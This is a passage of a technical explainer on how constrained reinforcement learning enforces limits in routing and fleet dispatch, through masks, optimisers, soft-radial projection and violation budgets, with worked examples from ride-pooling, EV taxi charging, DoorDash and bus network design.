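CaR's result comes from 10,000 test problems, so the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.03 per cent for problems drawn in the same way. These problems all have fixed stops, exactly known travel times and at least one valid solution.

CaR still benefited from masks, and the version in the table uses PIP's look-ahead mask during construction. Without that mask, CaR did only slightly worse on 50-stop problems, failing on 0.01 per cent. On 100-stop problems, it failed on 2.34 per cent without the mask and 0.02 per cent with it. These 100-stop problems had wider time windows than those used to test PIP and LMask, so the failure rates are not comparable with the earlier ones.

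### When masks make training worse

CaR's developers also trained a policy without masks. It still could not visit a customer twice, but it could choose stops that broke other limits. In a simple delivery problem where the only limit is vehicle capacity, removing the mask made routes slightly longer. With 50 customers, routes were on average 0.92 per cent longer than the best conventional solver's, compared with 0.86 per cent with the mask.

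The result was very different in a problem that combines vehicle capacity, time windows, a maximum route length and customers who send goods back. With 100 customers, a policy trained with a strict mask produced routes 7.0 per cent longer than those of OR-Tools, a widely used conventional solver. A policy trained with penalties for violations instead of the mask produced routes 1.6 per cent shorter than the solver's.

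Some routes built without a mask were invalid, so CaR's final step rebuilds routes with the mask on. The table shows the effect of each stage on the 100-customer problems for the version of CaR that removes and reinserts stops.

| Stage | Length relative to OR-Tools | Problems with no valid route |
|---|---|---|
| Construction without the mask | 1.7% shorter | 3.1% |
| Repair | 2.9% shorter | 1.9% |
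| Reconstruction with the mask | 2.4% shorter | 0% |

Enforcing every limit at the end lengthened routes by about 0.4 percentage points, far less than training with the mask from the start did. The final step can guarantee valid routes because another vehicle can leave the depot to serve any remaining customers. It can't guarantee them in the single-vehicle problem with time windows, so CaR depends on its repairs there.

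A correct mask can't exclude the best valid route, because that route contains no forbidden stops, so the damage must come from the way the policy learns. In the heavily constrained problem, the mask removed more than 60 per cent of the stops, leaving the policy few alternatives to compare. When only one stop remained, its probability was 1 whatever the network's scores, so the policy learned nothing from that step. Training with the mask settled after about 2,000 passes through newly generated problems, while training without it improved more slowly but ended with better routes. Bi and colleagues link this to earlier findings that removing too many actions makes policies overly conservative.

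A policy trained without a mask can also learn how large a violation is. For example, it can learn that one order of stops makes a customer two minutes late and another makes them twenty minutes late, whereas a mask blocks both. Invalid routes can also be useful intermediate steps. In one of CaR's runs, the repair policy found a valid route at the first step, moved through invalid routes from the second to the twelfth, and reached a shorter valid route at the thirteenth. A mask that required every intermediate route to be valid would have prevented that sequence. The comparison doesn't isolate the mask's effect, though, because the policy trained without it also had penalties in its reward.

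Sun, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Optimize*, trained a policy to plan a container ship's repeating route around a set of ports, while a simulator determined how much cargo the ship carried. They describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), and in their example of a constraint, a route may not exceed its maximum duration. They found that removing masks made the results much worse.

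The training method, however, uses four masks rather than a multiplier or a cost for violations. The masks enforce rules on which ports the ship can sail to next, whether it has room for more cargo, how often it may visit a port, and when the route may end. None of them covers the maximum duration. The policy receives the remaining time as an input, but its training objective does not include the zero budget, so only the simulator could enforce the duration limit.

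The method can also discourage an action without blocking it. Because the route repeats, a ship may deliver cargo it collected on the previous loop, so a delivery can come before its pickup. The policy subtracts 5 from the score of such a delivery, which divides its odds by about 148 but leaves it possible.

When the experimenters removed every mask except the one for sea links, the policy performed poorly throughout training, and penalties for undelivered cargo rose sharply. One likely reason is that the policy could now end a route early and leave cargo behind, which a mask normally prevents until few ports remain unvisited. The experiment also put nothing in place of the missing masks, whereas CaR replaced its mask with penalties during training and restored the mask for the final routes.

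## Correcting decisions with an optimiser

A mask rules out actions for one decision at a time, so it works poorly for limits that depend on many decisions at once, such as the limit on a fleet's total charging power. An optimiser can choose actions for the whole fleet in one step and accept only combinations that satisfy the limits. But an optimiser that uses only current requests doesn't account for how its choices affect later ones. Many systems therefore use a learned model to estimate the value of actions or to propose them, and use the optimiser to make the final choice.

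### Scoring groups of passengers

In 2020, Shah, Lowalekar and Varakantham introduced Neural Approximate Dynamic Programming (NeurADP), a ride-pooling method that combines a neural network with an integer program. An integer program is an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, such as 1 if a vehicle takes a group of passengers and 0 if it doesn't. Jiang, Xu and Varakantham (2026), in *Optimizing Ride-Pooling Operations with Extended Pickup and Drop-Off Flexibility*, extend this approach by letting passengers walk a short distance to and from the vehicle. Every 60 seconds, their method, FlexiPool,

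1. lists the groups of new requests that each vehicle could serve within its limits on seats, pickup delay and detour;
2. plans the fastest valid route for each group;
3. scores each group using a learned estimate of future reward;
4. solves an integer program that assigns groups to vehicles.

The first step starts with single requests and builds larger groups from them. If a vehicle can't serve a group, the method discards every larger group that contains it. Ten nearby requests can form 385 groups of up to four. If the vehicle can't serve four of these requests even individually, only 56 groups remain, and each remaining pair it can't serve together removes more.

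In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Jiang, Xu and Varakantham (2025) count a group as feasible if at least one route serves everyone in it within their pickup and detour limits. The planned route also includes the drop-offs of riders already on board. Because this check requires a complete route, it would have detected the dead end with A and B before the vehicle collected B. If travel times are as expected, the vehicle can always keep its current route and take no new riders, so the next round starts with at least one valid option.

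The score of a group is

immediate reward + γ × V(the vehicle's state after accepting the group)

where the neural network V estimates what the vehicle will earn later. The integer program maximises the total score, giving each vehicle exactly one group, which may be empty, and each request to at most one vehicle. Adding up separate estimates for each vehicle is an approximation. Two cars sent to the same suburb may each get credit for the same future passenger. FlexiPool reduces this problem with a network from a 2022 method called HIVES, which clusters vehicles and combines their values.

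Suppose vehicle 1 is carrying riders A and B, and A has 3 minutes of slack. Vehicle 2 is empty. Picking up rider C would delay A by 6 minutes, and picking up rider D would delay A by 2. C and D are travelling in opposite directions and can't share vehicle 2. The table gives invented scores in dollars, relative to taking no new riders.

| Vehicle | Group | Fare | Change in future value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
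| 1 | C | 8 | not calculated | infeasible, A would be 3 minutes late |
| 1 | D | 7 | −1 | 6 |
| 1 | C and D | 15 | not calculated | discarded, contains C |
| 2 | C | 8 | −3 | 5 |
| 2 | D | 7 | +2 | 9 |
| 2 | C and D | 15 | not calculated | infeasible |

The integer program sends vehicle 1 to D and vehicle 2 to C, for a total of 11 dollars. A dispatcher that took the highest score first would send vehicle 2 to D for 9 dollars and leave C without a ride.

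Surge pricing can't put C in vehicle 1, because the integer program's options don't include that assignment. This is the main advantage over a penalty, which a high enough fare can outweigh. Mistakes in the learned values can still affect who is served. If the network undervalued C's destination by another 6 dollars, C's score in vehicle 2 would fall to −1 and C would go unserved, but A would still arrive on time. That guarantee depends on the estimated travel times.

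Jiang and colleagues tested the method on New York taxi data with 1,000 four-seat vehicles, a maximum pickup delay of 5 minutes and a maximum detour of 10 minutes. NeurADP served 243,253 requests, HIVES 260,553 and FlexiPool 271,882. Most of the improvement over HIVES came from walking. In a separate comparison, HIVES served 255,562 requests; better route planning alone added 936, and walking alone added 13,803. All the methods use learned values, so the results don't show how much an optimiser gains from learning.

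The experiments also suggest that fleet size restricted service much more than the limits did in this setting. Raising the maximum pickup delay to 7 minutes and the maximum detour to 14 minutes slightly reduced the number of requests NeurADP served, to 241,543. Adding 500 vehicles increased the number served by 24 per cent.

DiDi's dispatcher divides the work in the same way when matching drivers to orders. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a two-week test in five cities that alternated between the learned dispatcher and the existing one every three hours. Driver income rose by about 1.3 per cent with the learned values. The gains were concentrated in the larger cities, and results in the smallest were flat or slightly negative. The survey notes that the existing matching system was already strong, which left little room for improvement.

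### From intentions to a fleet plan

Listing feasible groups is practical because a car has few seats. It doesn't work for charging a fleet, where 1,000 vehicles share one power limit and each can draw any amount up to its charger's maximum. In primal-dual robust soft actor-critic (PD-RSAC), a method from Nguyen and colleagues, a policy proposes actions and an optimiser corrects them. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and others to estimate their value, while encouraging some randomness.

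For each taxi, the policy chooses whether to serve an order, move to a neighbouring zone or charge. It then chooses a target, such as a particular order or station, and a power level if the taxi is to charge. Nguyen and colleagues call these choices intentions. A mask removes orders that would leave the battery below a safety buffer. A mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers and others can take any value, then chooses the actions that maximise

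trip revenue − driving cost − electricity cost − μ × (distance from the intentions)

The weight μ sets how closely the plan follows the policy. The plan must also satisfy these constraints:

- each taxi does exactly one task, and each order goes to at most one taxi;
- no station charges more taxis than it has plugs;
- total charging power stays within 7,000 kW;
- a charging taxi draws at least a minimum amount of power;
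- every battery stays between its lower and upper bounds.

Suppose three taxis intend to charge at 50 kW each, but the feeder has only 100 kW left. The optimiser could cut all three to about 33 kW. It could also leave two at 50 kW and send the third to a passenger, if the profit from the trip outweighs the penalty for departing from that taxi's intention. The optimiser is therefore more than a safety filter, because it can override an allowed intention when another action earns more.

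However, the objective covers only the current step. Charging costs money now and brings in revenue only later, so the optimiser is unlikely to charge a taxi unless the policy proposes it. The policy has to learn, for example, that a taxi should charge in the afternoon to be ready for the evening peak.

Checking one step is enough for the feeder limit, because the optimiser can reduce the power again at the next step. It is not always enough for the battery, because the charge left as a safety buffer after a trip may not be enough to reach a charger.

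### When the optimiser runs out of time

Mixed-integer programs can take a long time to solve, so Nguyen and colleagues allow the solver 3 seconds per decision. It uses branch and bound, which divides the problem into smaller ones and discards those that can't contain a better plan than the best valid one found so far. If time runs out, the fleet uses the best valid plan found, which may earn less than the best possible plan but satisfies the same constraints.

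If the solver hasn't found any valid plan, a simple rule takes over. It goes through the taxis from the lowest battery to the highest and gives each one the first of these options that is available:

1. the feasible order with the highest immediate reward;
2. the nearest charging station with a free plug, at the highest power the feeder can still supply;
3. the best move the battery allows, or staying where it is.

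The rule subtracts each taxi's charging power from the power still available, so the plan can't exceed the feeder limit. Because a taxi can always stay put, the rule always produces a valid plan. But it chooses orders by immediate reward and ignores the policy's proposed actions, so a fleet that relied on it often would lose much of the benefit of learning. Nguyen and colleagues say the rule is rarely used but don't report how often.

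In the paper's tests, each decision took about 5 seconds in total, well within the five-minute interval between decisions. The optimiser added more time to training because the method solves the optimisation problem at every simulated step. The full system took about seven days to train, 6.8 times as long as without the optimiser.

### Training against less favourable demand

PD-RSAC also tries to prepare the policy for demand and travel times that differ from the training data. Training starts from recorded scenarios, each of which gives the demand and travel time between every pair of zones. For each one, the method looks for a nearby scenario in which the fleet would do worse. It then trains the value estimates towards

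reward now − λρ + min [γᵏ × V(next state) + λ × distance from the recorded scenario]

The minimum is over nearby scenarios, which determine the next state. V is the estimated future reward, k is the number of time steps the action takes, and ρ sets how large a shift the method guards against. Here λ is a penalty on moving away from the recorded scenario and is unrelated to the penalty on violations in Lagrangian training.

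Suppose the estimated future reward is 100 dollars in the recorded scenario and 90 in a shifted scenario 0.2 away. If λ is 20, the shifted scenario scores 90 + 20 × 0.2 = 94, which is below 100, so training uses it. If λ is 60, the shifted scenario scores 90 + 60 × 0.2 = 102, so training uses the recorded one. The method raises λ when the chosen scenarios are more than 0.2 away and lowers it when they are closer.

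The distance also depends on the map, so a shift in demand that spreads smoothly over neighbouring zones counts as smaller than one that affects unconnected parts of the city. Nguyen and colleagues compare distributions of scenarios using the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one into the other. If the value estimate changes by at most L per unit of distance, its average falls by at most L × ρ under any distribution within ρ of the recorded one. With L = 100 dollars and their setting of ρ = 0.3, the average falls by at most 30 dollars.

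This bound applies to average reward, not violations. The optimiser can enforce the feeder limit without it, whatever the demand, because the operator controls charging power directly.

### The New York test

Nguyen and colleagues trained the PD-RSAC policy on 24 days of New York taxi trips and tested it on the next seven. It earned $1.22 million in net profit, compared with $0.70 million for the best of the other methods, a multi-agent algorithm called MADDPG, and $0.63 million for plain SAC.

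Peak feeder load also differed widely between the methods. Plain SAC was the uncorrected policy that peaked at about 14,465 kW. MAPPO, a version of PPO that treats each taxi as a separate decision-maker, stayed within the 7,000 kW limit without an optimiser but peaked at only about 3,000 kW. PD-RSAC used almost all the available power, peaking at 6,999 kW. A real operator would probably give the optimiser a lower limit to allow for chargers that draw slightly more than instructed.

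The reward in the study includes revenue, driving, electricity and service quality, but no penalty for exceeding the feeder limit, so plain SAC had no direct incentive to stay within it. The test shows that a policy trained without such a penalty can overload the feeder, but not how well a policy trained to avoid overloads would do. The study includes no constrained reinforcement learning, such as PPO-Lagrangian or Constrained Policy Optimization, so it can't show whether an optimiser works better than a multiplier.

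Nguyen and colleagues also removed parts of PD-RSAC one at a time.

| Version | Net profit | Revenue | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | $1.22 million | $2.32 million | 7.0 days |
| No robust training | $1.18 million | $2.22 million | 5.7 days |
| Robust training, but distance ignores the map | $1.14 million | $2.24 million | 6.0 days |
| No optimiser | $0.66 million | $1.61 million | 1.0 day |

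Removing the optimiser cut profit almost in half. Part of the loss may come from actions that broke limits or conflicted with each other, such as two taxis heading for the same order, and part from losing the optimiser's search for the most profitable assignment at each step. Testing a version in which the optimiser only corrected violations would show how much each contributes.

The evidence for robust training is weaker. It raised profit by about 3 per cent, which could be variation between training runs. With a distance measure that ignored the map, it lowered profit. The comparison measured profit rather than violations, and the test week was the last week of the data, not a deliberate demand shift. The results therefore provide little evidence of how the method would perform during a transit strike or a large concert.

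### Learning through a correction

An optimiser can also make training harder. Suppose a policy controls total charging power and the limit is 7 MW. If the optimiser moves every excessive proposal to the nearest allowed value, proposals of 8, 10 and 14 MW all become 7 MW and earn the same reward. If 6 MW would be better, a policy that proposes 14 MW can't learn this from small changes, because proposals of 13.9 and 14.1 MW earn the same reward and the gradient is therefore zero.

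When a policy proposes several quantities, the correction usually removes only part of the gradient. Suppose a dispatcher has 10 cars to divide between two zones. If the policy proposes 8 and 6 cars, the nearest valid allocation is 6 and 4, which is also the nearest to 9 and 7. The policy can still learn to move cars from one zone to the other, but not whether to raise or lower both numbers by the same amount. Each additional limit that restricts the corrected allocation can remove the gradient in another direction.

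PD-RSAC gets around this with a straight-through estimator, which calculates gradients as if the optimiser had left the relevant parts of the proposal unchanged. A policy that proposed 14 MW would learn to lower its proposal if less power would earn more. The gradient is only approximate, because lowering the proposal from 14 to 13 MW does not change the power the fleet draws.

Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, propose a projection that sends every proposal to a different allowed action. It starts from an anchor, a point inside the allowed set. For a proposal u outside the set, the method finds the point q where the line from the anchor to u crosses the boundary. If u is already allowed, q is u itself. The final action is

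anchor + r × (q − anchor)

where r is a number below 1 that increases with the distance between the proposal and the anchor. A more extreme proposal therefore leads to an action closer to the boundary but never on it.

The table applies the method to charging power between 0 and 7 MW, with the anchor at 3.5 MW. It uses one of the formulas for r that Schneider and Kuhn suggest, r = 0.5 + 0.5d²/(d² + 10), where d is the distance from the anchor in megawatts.

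| Proposal | Nearest allowed value | Soft-radial result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 MW | 6 MW | 5.23 MW |
| 8 MW | 7 MW | 6.42 MW |
| 10 MW | 7 MW | 6.67 MW |
| 14 MW | 7 MW | 6.85 MW |

The excessive proposals now produce different results, so the policy can learn from the differences between them. These differences shrink as the proposals grow. Raising the proposal by 1 MW raises actual power by about 0.17 MW near 8 MW, but by only about 0.03 MW near 14 MW. The projection also changes the allowed proposal of 6 MW, so Schneider and Kuhn intend it for use throughout training, not for correcting a finished policy. If the best action is to use the full 7 MW, the policy can approach it but never reach it.

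Their ride-sharing test divided a fleet among 150 zones of a city, with no more than 10 per cent of the available vehicles allowed in any one zone. The aim was to serve as much of the next period's demand as possible. All the methods in the table enforced the cap, and each result is the average of five training runs.

| Method | Demand served | Training time | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal projection, to the nearest allowed point | 72% | 80 s | 10.7 ms |
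| DC3, repeated corrections | 84% | 61 s | 17.2 ms |
| HardNet, designed for linear limits | 84% | 45 s | 13.6 ms |
| RAYEN, stops at the boundary on the way out from an interior point | 84% | 18 s | 0.8 ms |
| Soft-radial projection | 84% | 16 s | 0.9 ms |

Orthogonal projection served noticeably less demand, which Schneider and Kuhn attribute to lost gradients. RAYEN also sends many proposals to the same action, yet it did as well as the soft-radial method. One likely reason is that RAYEN loses only the direction along the line from its interior point, while orthogonal projection loses one for every limit it runs into. It can lose many directions with 150 zones, since many of them may receive no cars. In a separate test on investment portfolios, the soft-radial method did better than both, with a risk-adjusted return of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for RAYEN and 0.44 for orthogonal projection.

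A policy without the 10 per cent cap also served 84 per cent of demand, so the cap had little effect on service in this test. Detour caps would be harder to handle. The soft-radial method requires a convex set, one that contains every point on the line between any two of its points. Fleet allocations meet this condition if fractions of a car are allowed, but passenger assignments don't because a passenger can't be split between cars. The allowed assignments also change whenever a rider's slack changes, so the method would need extra computation to find a new anchor each time.

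### Choosing which requests to serve now

A dispatcher that processes requests in batches can also postpone some of them. *Combinatorial Optimization Augmented Machine Learning for Dynamic Electric Autonomous Dial-a-Ride Problem* (Su and Ricard, 2026) presents a method that learns when this is worthwhile. At fixed intervals, a statistical model gives each waiting request a prize, a number for the benefit of serving it now. An optimiser then weighs the prizes against the cost of the routes.

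Suppose putting C on a route now would add the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving. If C's prize is worth 15 minutes, the optimiser serves C now, but if it is worth 10, the optimiser leaves C for the next round, when a better match may appear.

The model influences which requests are served through the prizes, but the optimiser selects them at the same time as it plans routes, schedules and charging. If a learned policy first accepted requests and a separate program then inserted them into routes, the policy could accept C before anyone had checked that it fits. The optimiser selects C only if it also finds a route that meets the limits. The limits include seats, time windows, battery charge and a maximum ride time for each passenger, which Jacobsen and colleagues' mask doesn't check.

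Training also differs from reinforcement learning by trial and error. Su and Ricard generate training data with a solver that is given all the requests in advance, and they train the model to improve the optimiser's final decisions. The prizes only have to lead to good routes and don't have to predict any quantity that an operator could measure, such as a fare.

In 320 test problems, the method's objective values were 8.7 to 14.3 per cent lower (better) than those of standard alternatives. The objective can include vehicle travel time and passengers' extra ride time. On average, the method did 4.8 per cent worse than a reference method that knew future requests. Problems with nearly 500 requests took about 6 seconds on average, partly because the optimiser uses a fast heuristic, which looks for good routes without proving they are the best.

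Revising the parts of a route that a vehicle had not yet driven improved the results substantially and reduced the number of vehicles needed. Making decisions more often did not always help. However, Su and Ricard assume that the fleet is large enough to serve every request eventually, so the tests do not cover the hardest choice for a pooling operator, whether to refuse a passenger or break a limit.

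### DoorDash's dispatch system

DoorDash, an American food-delivery company, uses learning and optimisation together in live operation. *Using ML and Optimization to Solve DoorDash’s Dispatch Problem* (Weinstein, 2021) describes an earlier version of the system, called DeepRed. The company announced a redesign in 2026. According to InfoQ's *DoorDash Scales Dispatch 10x While Maintaining 99.99% Peak Availability* (2026), the new system separates coordination from computation and can process ten times as much work. The 99.99% figure measures how reliably the software runs, not how often deliveries meet their limits.

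Wu, Hou and Xie (2026), engineers at the company, describe the learned part in more detail in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation*. Their policy adjusts how much the optimiser values fast delivery compared with efficient use of couriers. About every 20 seconds, it multiplies the standard weight on delivery speed by a factor chosen for each store from 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. The optimiser then assigns orders to couriers and enforces the constraints.

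Suppose giving two orders to one courier would save 6 minutes of courier time but delay one customer by 5 minutes. At the standard weight, each minute of customer delay counts as 1.1 minutes of courier time, so the delay counts as 5.5 minutes and the optimiser combines the orders. Multiplying that weight by a factor of 1.2 raises the 5.5 minutes to 6.6, so the optimiser uses two couriers.

The policy bases its choice on the number of outstanding deliveries, the local supply of couriers and how long couriers have been waiting at the store. Its reward is the negative of a weighted average of delivery time and extra courier time across the surrounding region. Wu and colleagues trained it on records from live operation, first with random factors and then with a mixture of random and learned ones. To limit the effect on customers, they collected this data in only 0.5 per cent of regions at a time.

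In a two-week test, about 4,000 regions switched at random between the policy and the standard weight every two hours. The policy increased the share of orders delivered in batches by about 0.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 47.5 per cent. Courier time per delivery fell by 1.3 seconds, or about 0.1 per cent. Delivery times did not change significantly.

About 2.1 per cent of deliveries were more than 20 minutes late with either version, so the optimiser's constraints don't guarantee punctual delivery. Wu and colleagues refer to these constraints only in general terms, and the test doesn't measure how often orders break them. They warn that a policy trained on past records depends heavily on stable market conditions. If conditions change, the policy may choose the wrong factor, but the design prevents it from moving the weight by more than 20 per cent or assigning an order that the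 optimiser's constraints forbid.

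## What happens to learned compliance when demand changes

A policy that keeps average violations within a limit during training does so for the demand in its training data. The average depends on how often each kind of trip occurs, so when that mix changes, violations can exceed the limit even though the policy makes the same choices as before.

### The same policy with more peak trips

In the earlier example, a policy breaks detour caps on 5 per cent of peak trips and on no others. With a fifth of trips at peak, it just meets its budget of 1 per cent. Suppose a new office district raises the peak share to 60 per cent:

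0.60 × 5% + 0.40 × 0% = 3%

On a platform with 100,000 trips a day, a violation rate of 3% instead of 1% means 3,000 broken caps a day instead of 1,000. The multiplier can't correct this, because it changes only during training.

Conditions at peak are also likely to get worse. More requests per car mean fuller cars and less slack, so the violation rate at peak might rise from 5 to 8 per cent, which would bring the overall rate to 4.8 per cent. The larger peak share accounts for 2 percentage points of the total increase, and worse conditions at peak account for 1.8.

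Separate budgets for peak and off-peak trips protect against a change in the mix of trips. If a policy breaks at most 1 per cent of caps in each group, it breaks at most 1 per cent overall, however the trips divide between them. But separate budgets don't stop the violation rate on peak trips from rising when cars get fuller.

If the peak share instead fell to 10 per cent, the overall rate would be 0.5 per cent, and the policy would be refusing passengers it could serve within the budget. An operator can correct either problem by resuming training on recent trips. However, if the training batches consist of real trips, passengers will arrive late before the multiplier rises.

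New demand can also produce states that training never covered, such as forty requests from one stadium within a minute. The network still scores every possible assignment, but training never corrected its scores for those states.

### How far the average can move

A standard inequality limits the change in expected cost. If the cost always lies between c_min and c_max, then

|new expected cost − old expected cost| ≤ (c_max − c_min) × D

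D is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, the largest difference between their probabilities for any single event. In the example, the probability of a peak trip rises from 0.2 to 0.6, so D is 0.4 if nothing else changes.

If each trip is scored 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the inequality allows the violation rate to rise by up to 40 percentage points, but the actual rise is 2. If the operator knows that each group's violation rate stays fixed and lies between 0 and 5 per cent, the bound falls to 5% × 0.4, or 2 percentage points, which matches the actual rise.

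The bound is looser for whole days. A day on this platform can have from 0 to 100,000 broken caps, so a D of only 0.01 allows an average of 1,000 more per day. The expected number could therefore double if one day in a hundred were of a new kind.

Small differences also build up within an episode. Suppose new demand changes the distribution of the next state by at most 0.001 at each step, and each overloaded step costs 1. After t steps, the distribution of states may have moved by 0.001 × t. Over an episode of 144 steps, this allows

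0.001 × (144 × 143) / 2 ≈ 10.3

additional overloaded steps. That is no help to an operator with a budget of 0.001 overloads a day.

A violation budget of exactly zero is more reliable when demand changes. If a policy never breaks a limit on any kind of day that can occur in training, it won't start breaking limits just because some of those days become more common. New violations can come only from kinds of day that could not occur in training. For example, a policy that exceeds caps only in snow may pass every test during a mild winter, then exceed them daily once a harsh winter comes.

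### An accessibility limit in Shenzhen

In *Scalable Ride-Sourcing Vehicle Rebalancing with Service Accessibility Guarantee*, Jusup, Pásztor and colleagues (2025) trained policies to reposition idle vehicles while keeping some available across the city, then tested them with demand that differed from the training data. They simulated 18,000 vehicles in central Shenzhen between 16:00 and 22:00, using taxi records from 2016.

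The method treats the fleet as a distribution over the map instead of tracking each car, so the same policy works for different fleet sizes. The policy directs each vehicle based on its location, the distribution of all vehicles and the current demand. It can therefore react to a change in demand, although it learned its responses from historical patterns.

The limit is a minimum entropy for the distribution of available vehicles across zones. Entropy is highest when every zone has the same share. By the usual definition, a fleet spread evenly over n zones has an entropy of ln n, so the maximum for the map's 471 usable zones is about 6.15. A minimum of 50 per cent of the maximum is easy to satisfy, because an even spread over 22 zones is enough. A minimum of 85 per cent requires an even spread over 188 zones, or a less even spread over more.

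Training enforces the minimum with a log barrier, which adds this term to the reward at each step:

λ × log(entropy − minimum)

Jusup and colleagues set λ to 1. The log-barrier term is then 0 when entropy exceeds the minimum by 1, −2.3 when the margin is 0.1, and −4.6 when it is 0.01, and it falls without bound as entropy approaches the minimum. A log barrier therefore discourages the policy from coming close to the limit, whereas an ordinary penalty applies only once the policy breaks it.

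The resulting policies were conservative. One trained with the 50 per cent minimum also met the 85 per cent minimum in evaluation, while a policy trained without a limit fell below 85 per cent almost immediately. Raising the barrier weight λ to 100 for the 50 per cent policy reduced its average reward from 0.61 to 0.24 and added little slack.

In theory, the barrier keeps entropy above the minimum because the objective is undefined below it. But training calculates entropy from historical demand and a model of how vehicles match with riders, so the barrier doesn't guarantee the minimum when demand is different.

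Jusup and colleagues tested three changes in demand: small random noise in the number of requests, a shuffled order of demand levels over the evening, and a sudden surge in one part of the city. Accessibility, the share of zones with at least one available vehicle, remained stable with noise. With shuffled demand, it rose slightly for the policies with a 50 per cent minimum and fell by an almost negligible amount for the policy with an 85 per cent minimum. It also rose when no vehicles repositioned, so the shuffled evening was probably easier to serve.

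The surge affected four north-eastern zones between 20:00 and 21:00, as a concert might. At the usual low demand in these zones, every policy served all requests. With 1,300 requests, the policies with an accessibility limit served 70 to 85 per cent, while two conventional repositioning methods and a fleet that didn't reposition served 30 to 40 per cent. With 5,200 requests, even the policies with a limit served fewer than half.

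Accessibility stayed high throughout the surge because a zone with one free car counts as accessible however many people are waiting. The entropy limit would also do little for these four zones, because a fleet-wide limit can be met while service fails locally. If the four had no available vehicles and the other 467 zones shared the available vehicles equally, entropy would still be 99.9 per cent of its maximum.

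The limit did help prepare the fleet for demand that the training data didn't contain, because it kept cars in quiet areas. Of the policies tested, the one trained without the limit performed worst in the surge zones, because it had learned to keep few vehicles there, and the one with the strictest limit performed best. A real platform might respond less well, because the simulation provides demand estimates for each 20-minute interval, while a dispatcher may learn of a concert only when the crowd starts requesting rides.

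### From small cities to Laval

A limit can also fail when the problem becomes much larger. Holliday, El-Geneidy and Dudek (2024), in *Learning Heuristics for Transit Network Design and Improvement with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to help design bus networks. A network must connect every pair of places that people want to travel between, using a fixed number of routes with a limited number of stops each. The construction process enforces the route and stop limits directly, but in the original version only a penalty encouraged the policy to connect every pair.

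The policies were trained on artificial cities with 20 places. In experiments on five benchmark cities with 15 to 127 places, none of the networks broke a limit. Holliday and colleagues then applied the method to Laval, a suburb of Montreal that they represented with 632 places and 43 routes, and the method consistently left some pairs of places unconnected.

The design of the penalty may be part of the reason. It equals

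5 × (share of pairs unconnected + 0.1 if any pair is unconnected)

In a training city with 190 pairs, connecting one more pair lowers the penalty by about 0.026. If all 199,396 pairs in Laval had demand, connecting one more would lower it by only 0.000025. Connecting the last missing pair lowers the penalty by a further 0.5, but until then, each pair the search connects in a city that large barely changes the penalty.

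The city's size, its streets and the number of routes changed along with demand, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of demand. A version of the search that made its changes without the policy also failed, although it started from a network the policy had built.

Holliday and colleagues solved the problem by changing which actions the process allows while any pair remains unconnected:

- it can't finish a route that it could still extend;
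- if some extensions would connect a missing pair, it must choose one of those.

Every network then connected all the required pairs, even though the policies had been trained without these rules. With equal weight on passengers' time and operating cost, the networks had 19 per cent less total route time than Laval's existing network, and the average trip was 30 per cent shorter.

The new rules act as a mask that looks one extension ahead, but the process could still use up its routes before connecting everyone. A transit agency can at least check the finished network before any buses run, which a dispatcher handling live requests can't do.

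### Lower reward and broken limits

Studies of changed conditions often report how much reward a policy loses, which matters to an operator but doesn't show whether the policy breaks more limits. A policy can keep its reward up by accepting late arrivals, or lose reward by turning away passengers it can't serve in time.

*RideSkill* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested pooled dispatch in Manhattan with fleets of 200 to 1,500 cars, speeds of 20 to 50 km/h and one to eight seats per car. Its method uses a language model during training to write rules for scoring assignments, and a learned program then chooses which rules to apply to each car. The paper compared this method with three reinforcement-learning methods trained for 1,000 four-seat cars at 35 km/h.

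These three methods' average detours were 2.0 to 2.4 times as long in tests that changed the fleet size as in tests that changed only the hour of the day. RideSkill's average detour hardly differed between the two sets of tests. Its average reward was also the highest in every set, but the comparison doesn't include the share of riders whose detours exceeded any particular cap. A doubled average might mean slightly longer rides for everyone or very long ones for a few.

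In RideSkill, an integer program assigns passengers and can't give a car more of them than it has free seats, so the seat limit doesn't depend on learning. The reinforcement-learning methods couldn't run with more than four seats because their networks accept a fixed number of inputs. An operator would notice that failure immediately, but not a gradual rise in late arrivals.

In other studies, reward is the right measure because the model makes it impossible to break the limit. Dai, Wu and Zhang (2025), in *Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation*, trained a policy called Atomic-PPO for 300 electric robotaxis in Manhattan. With plenty of chargers, it earned 91 per cent of a theoretical upper bound on reward. In the model, a car can accept a trip only if it has enough charge to complete it, and each journey uses a fixed amount of charge. A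 change in demand can therefore reduce revenue but can't make a car run out of charge with a passenger on board.

Dai and colleagues also test the policy under shifted demand. Good results in these tests show that the policy still earns well, but not that learning preserved the battery limit, because the limit would hold in the model under any policy. A car could still end a trip in a region without a charger and with too little charge to leave, which would lower later reward without counting as a violation.

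### A confidence bound for flexible bus routes

One proposed safeguard estimates how a new policy will perform before it goes into service. *Hi-CoLA* (Kang, Koutsopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this to buses that can leave their fixed route to collect waiting passengers. It uses records of an existing policy to calculate a lower bound on the new policy's expected return, measured mainly by the number of passengers served.

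The calculation relies on importance sampling, which weights each recorded run by how likely the new policy is to make the same choices. Suppose the old policy had a 20 per cent chance of deviating at a stop and the new one has a 40 per cent chance. A run with one such deviation gets a weight of 2, and a run with two gets a weight of 4, if the policies agree on everything else. The method scales each run's return to between 0 and 1, multiplies it by the weight and caps the result at a value κ. With n runs, the lower bound is

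average − 7κ ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − s√(2 ln(2/δ) / (n − 1))

where s is the standard deviation of the capped values and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. Kang and colleagues set δ to 10 per cent. If the average is 0.70, s is 0.3 and κ is 5, then 1,000 runs give a lower bound of 0.64, but 100 runs give only 0.27.

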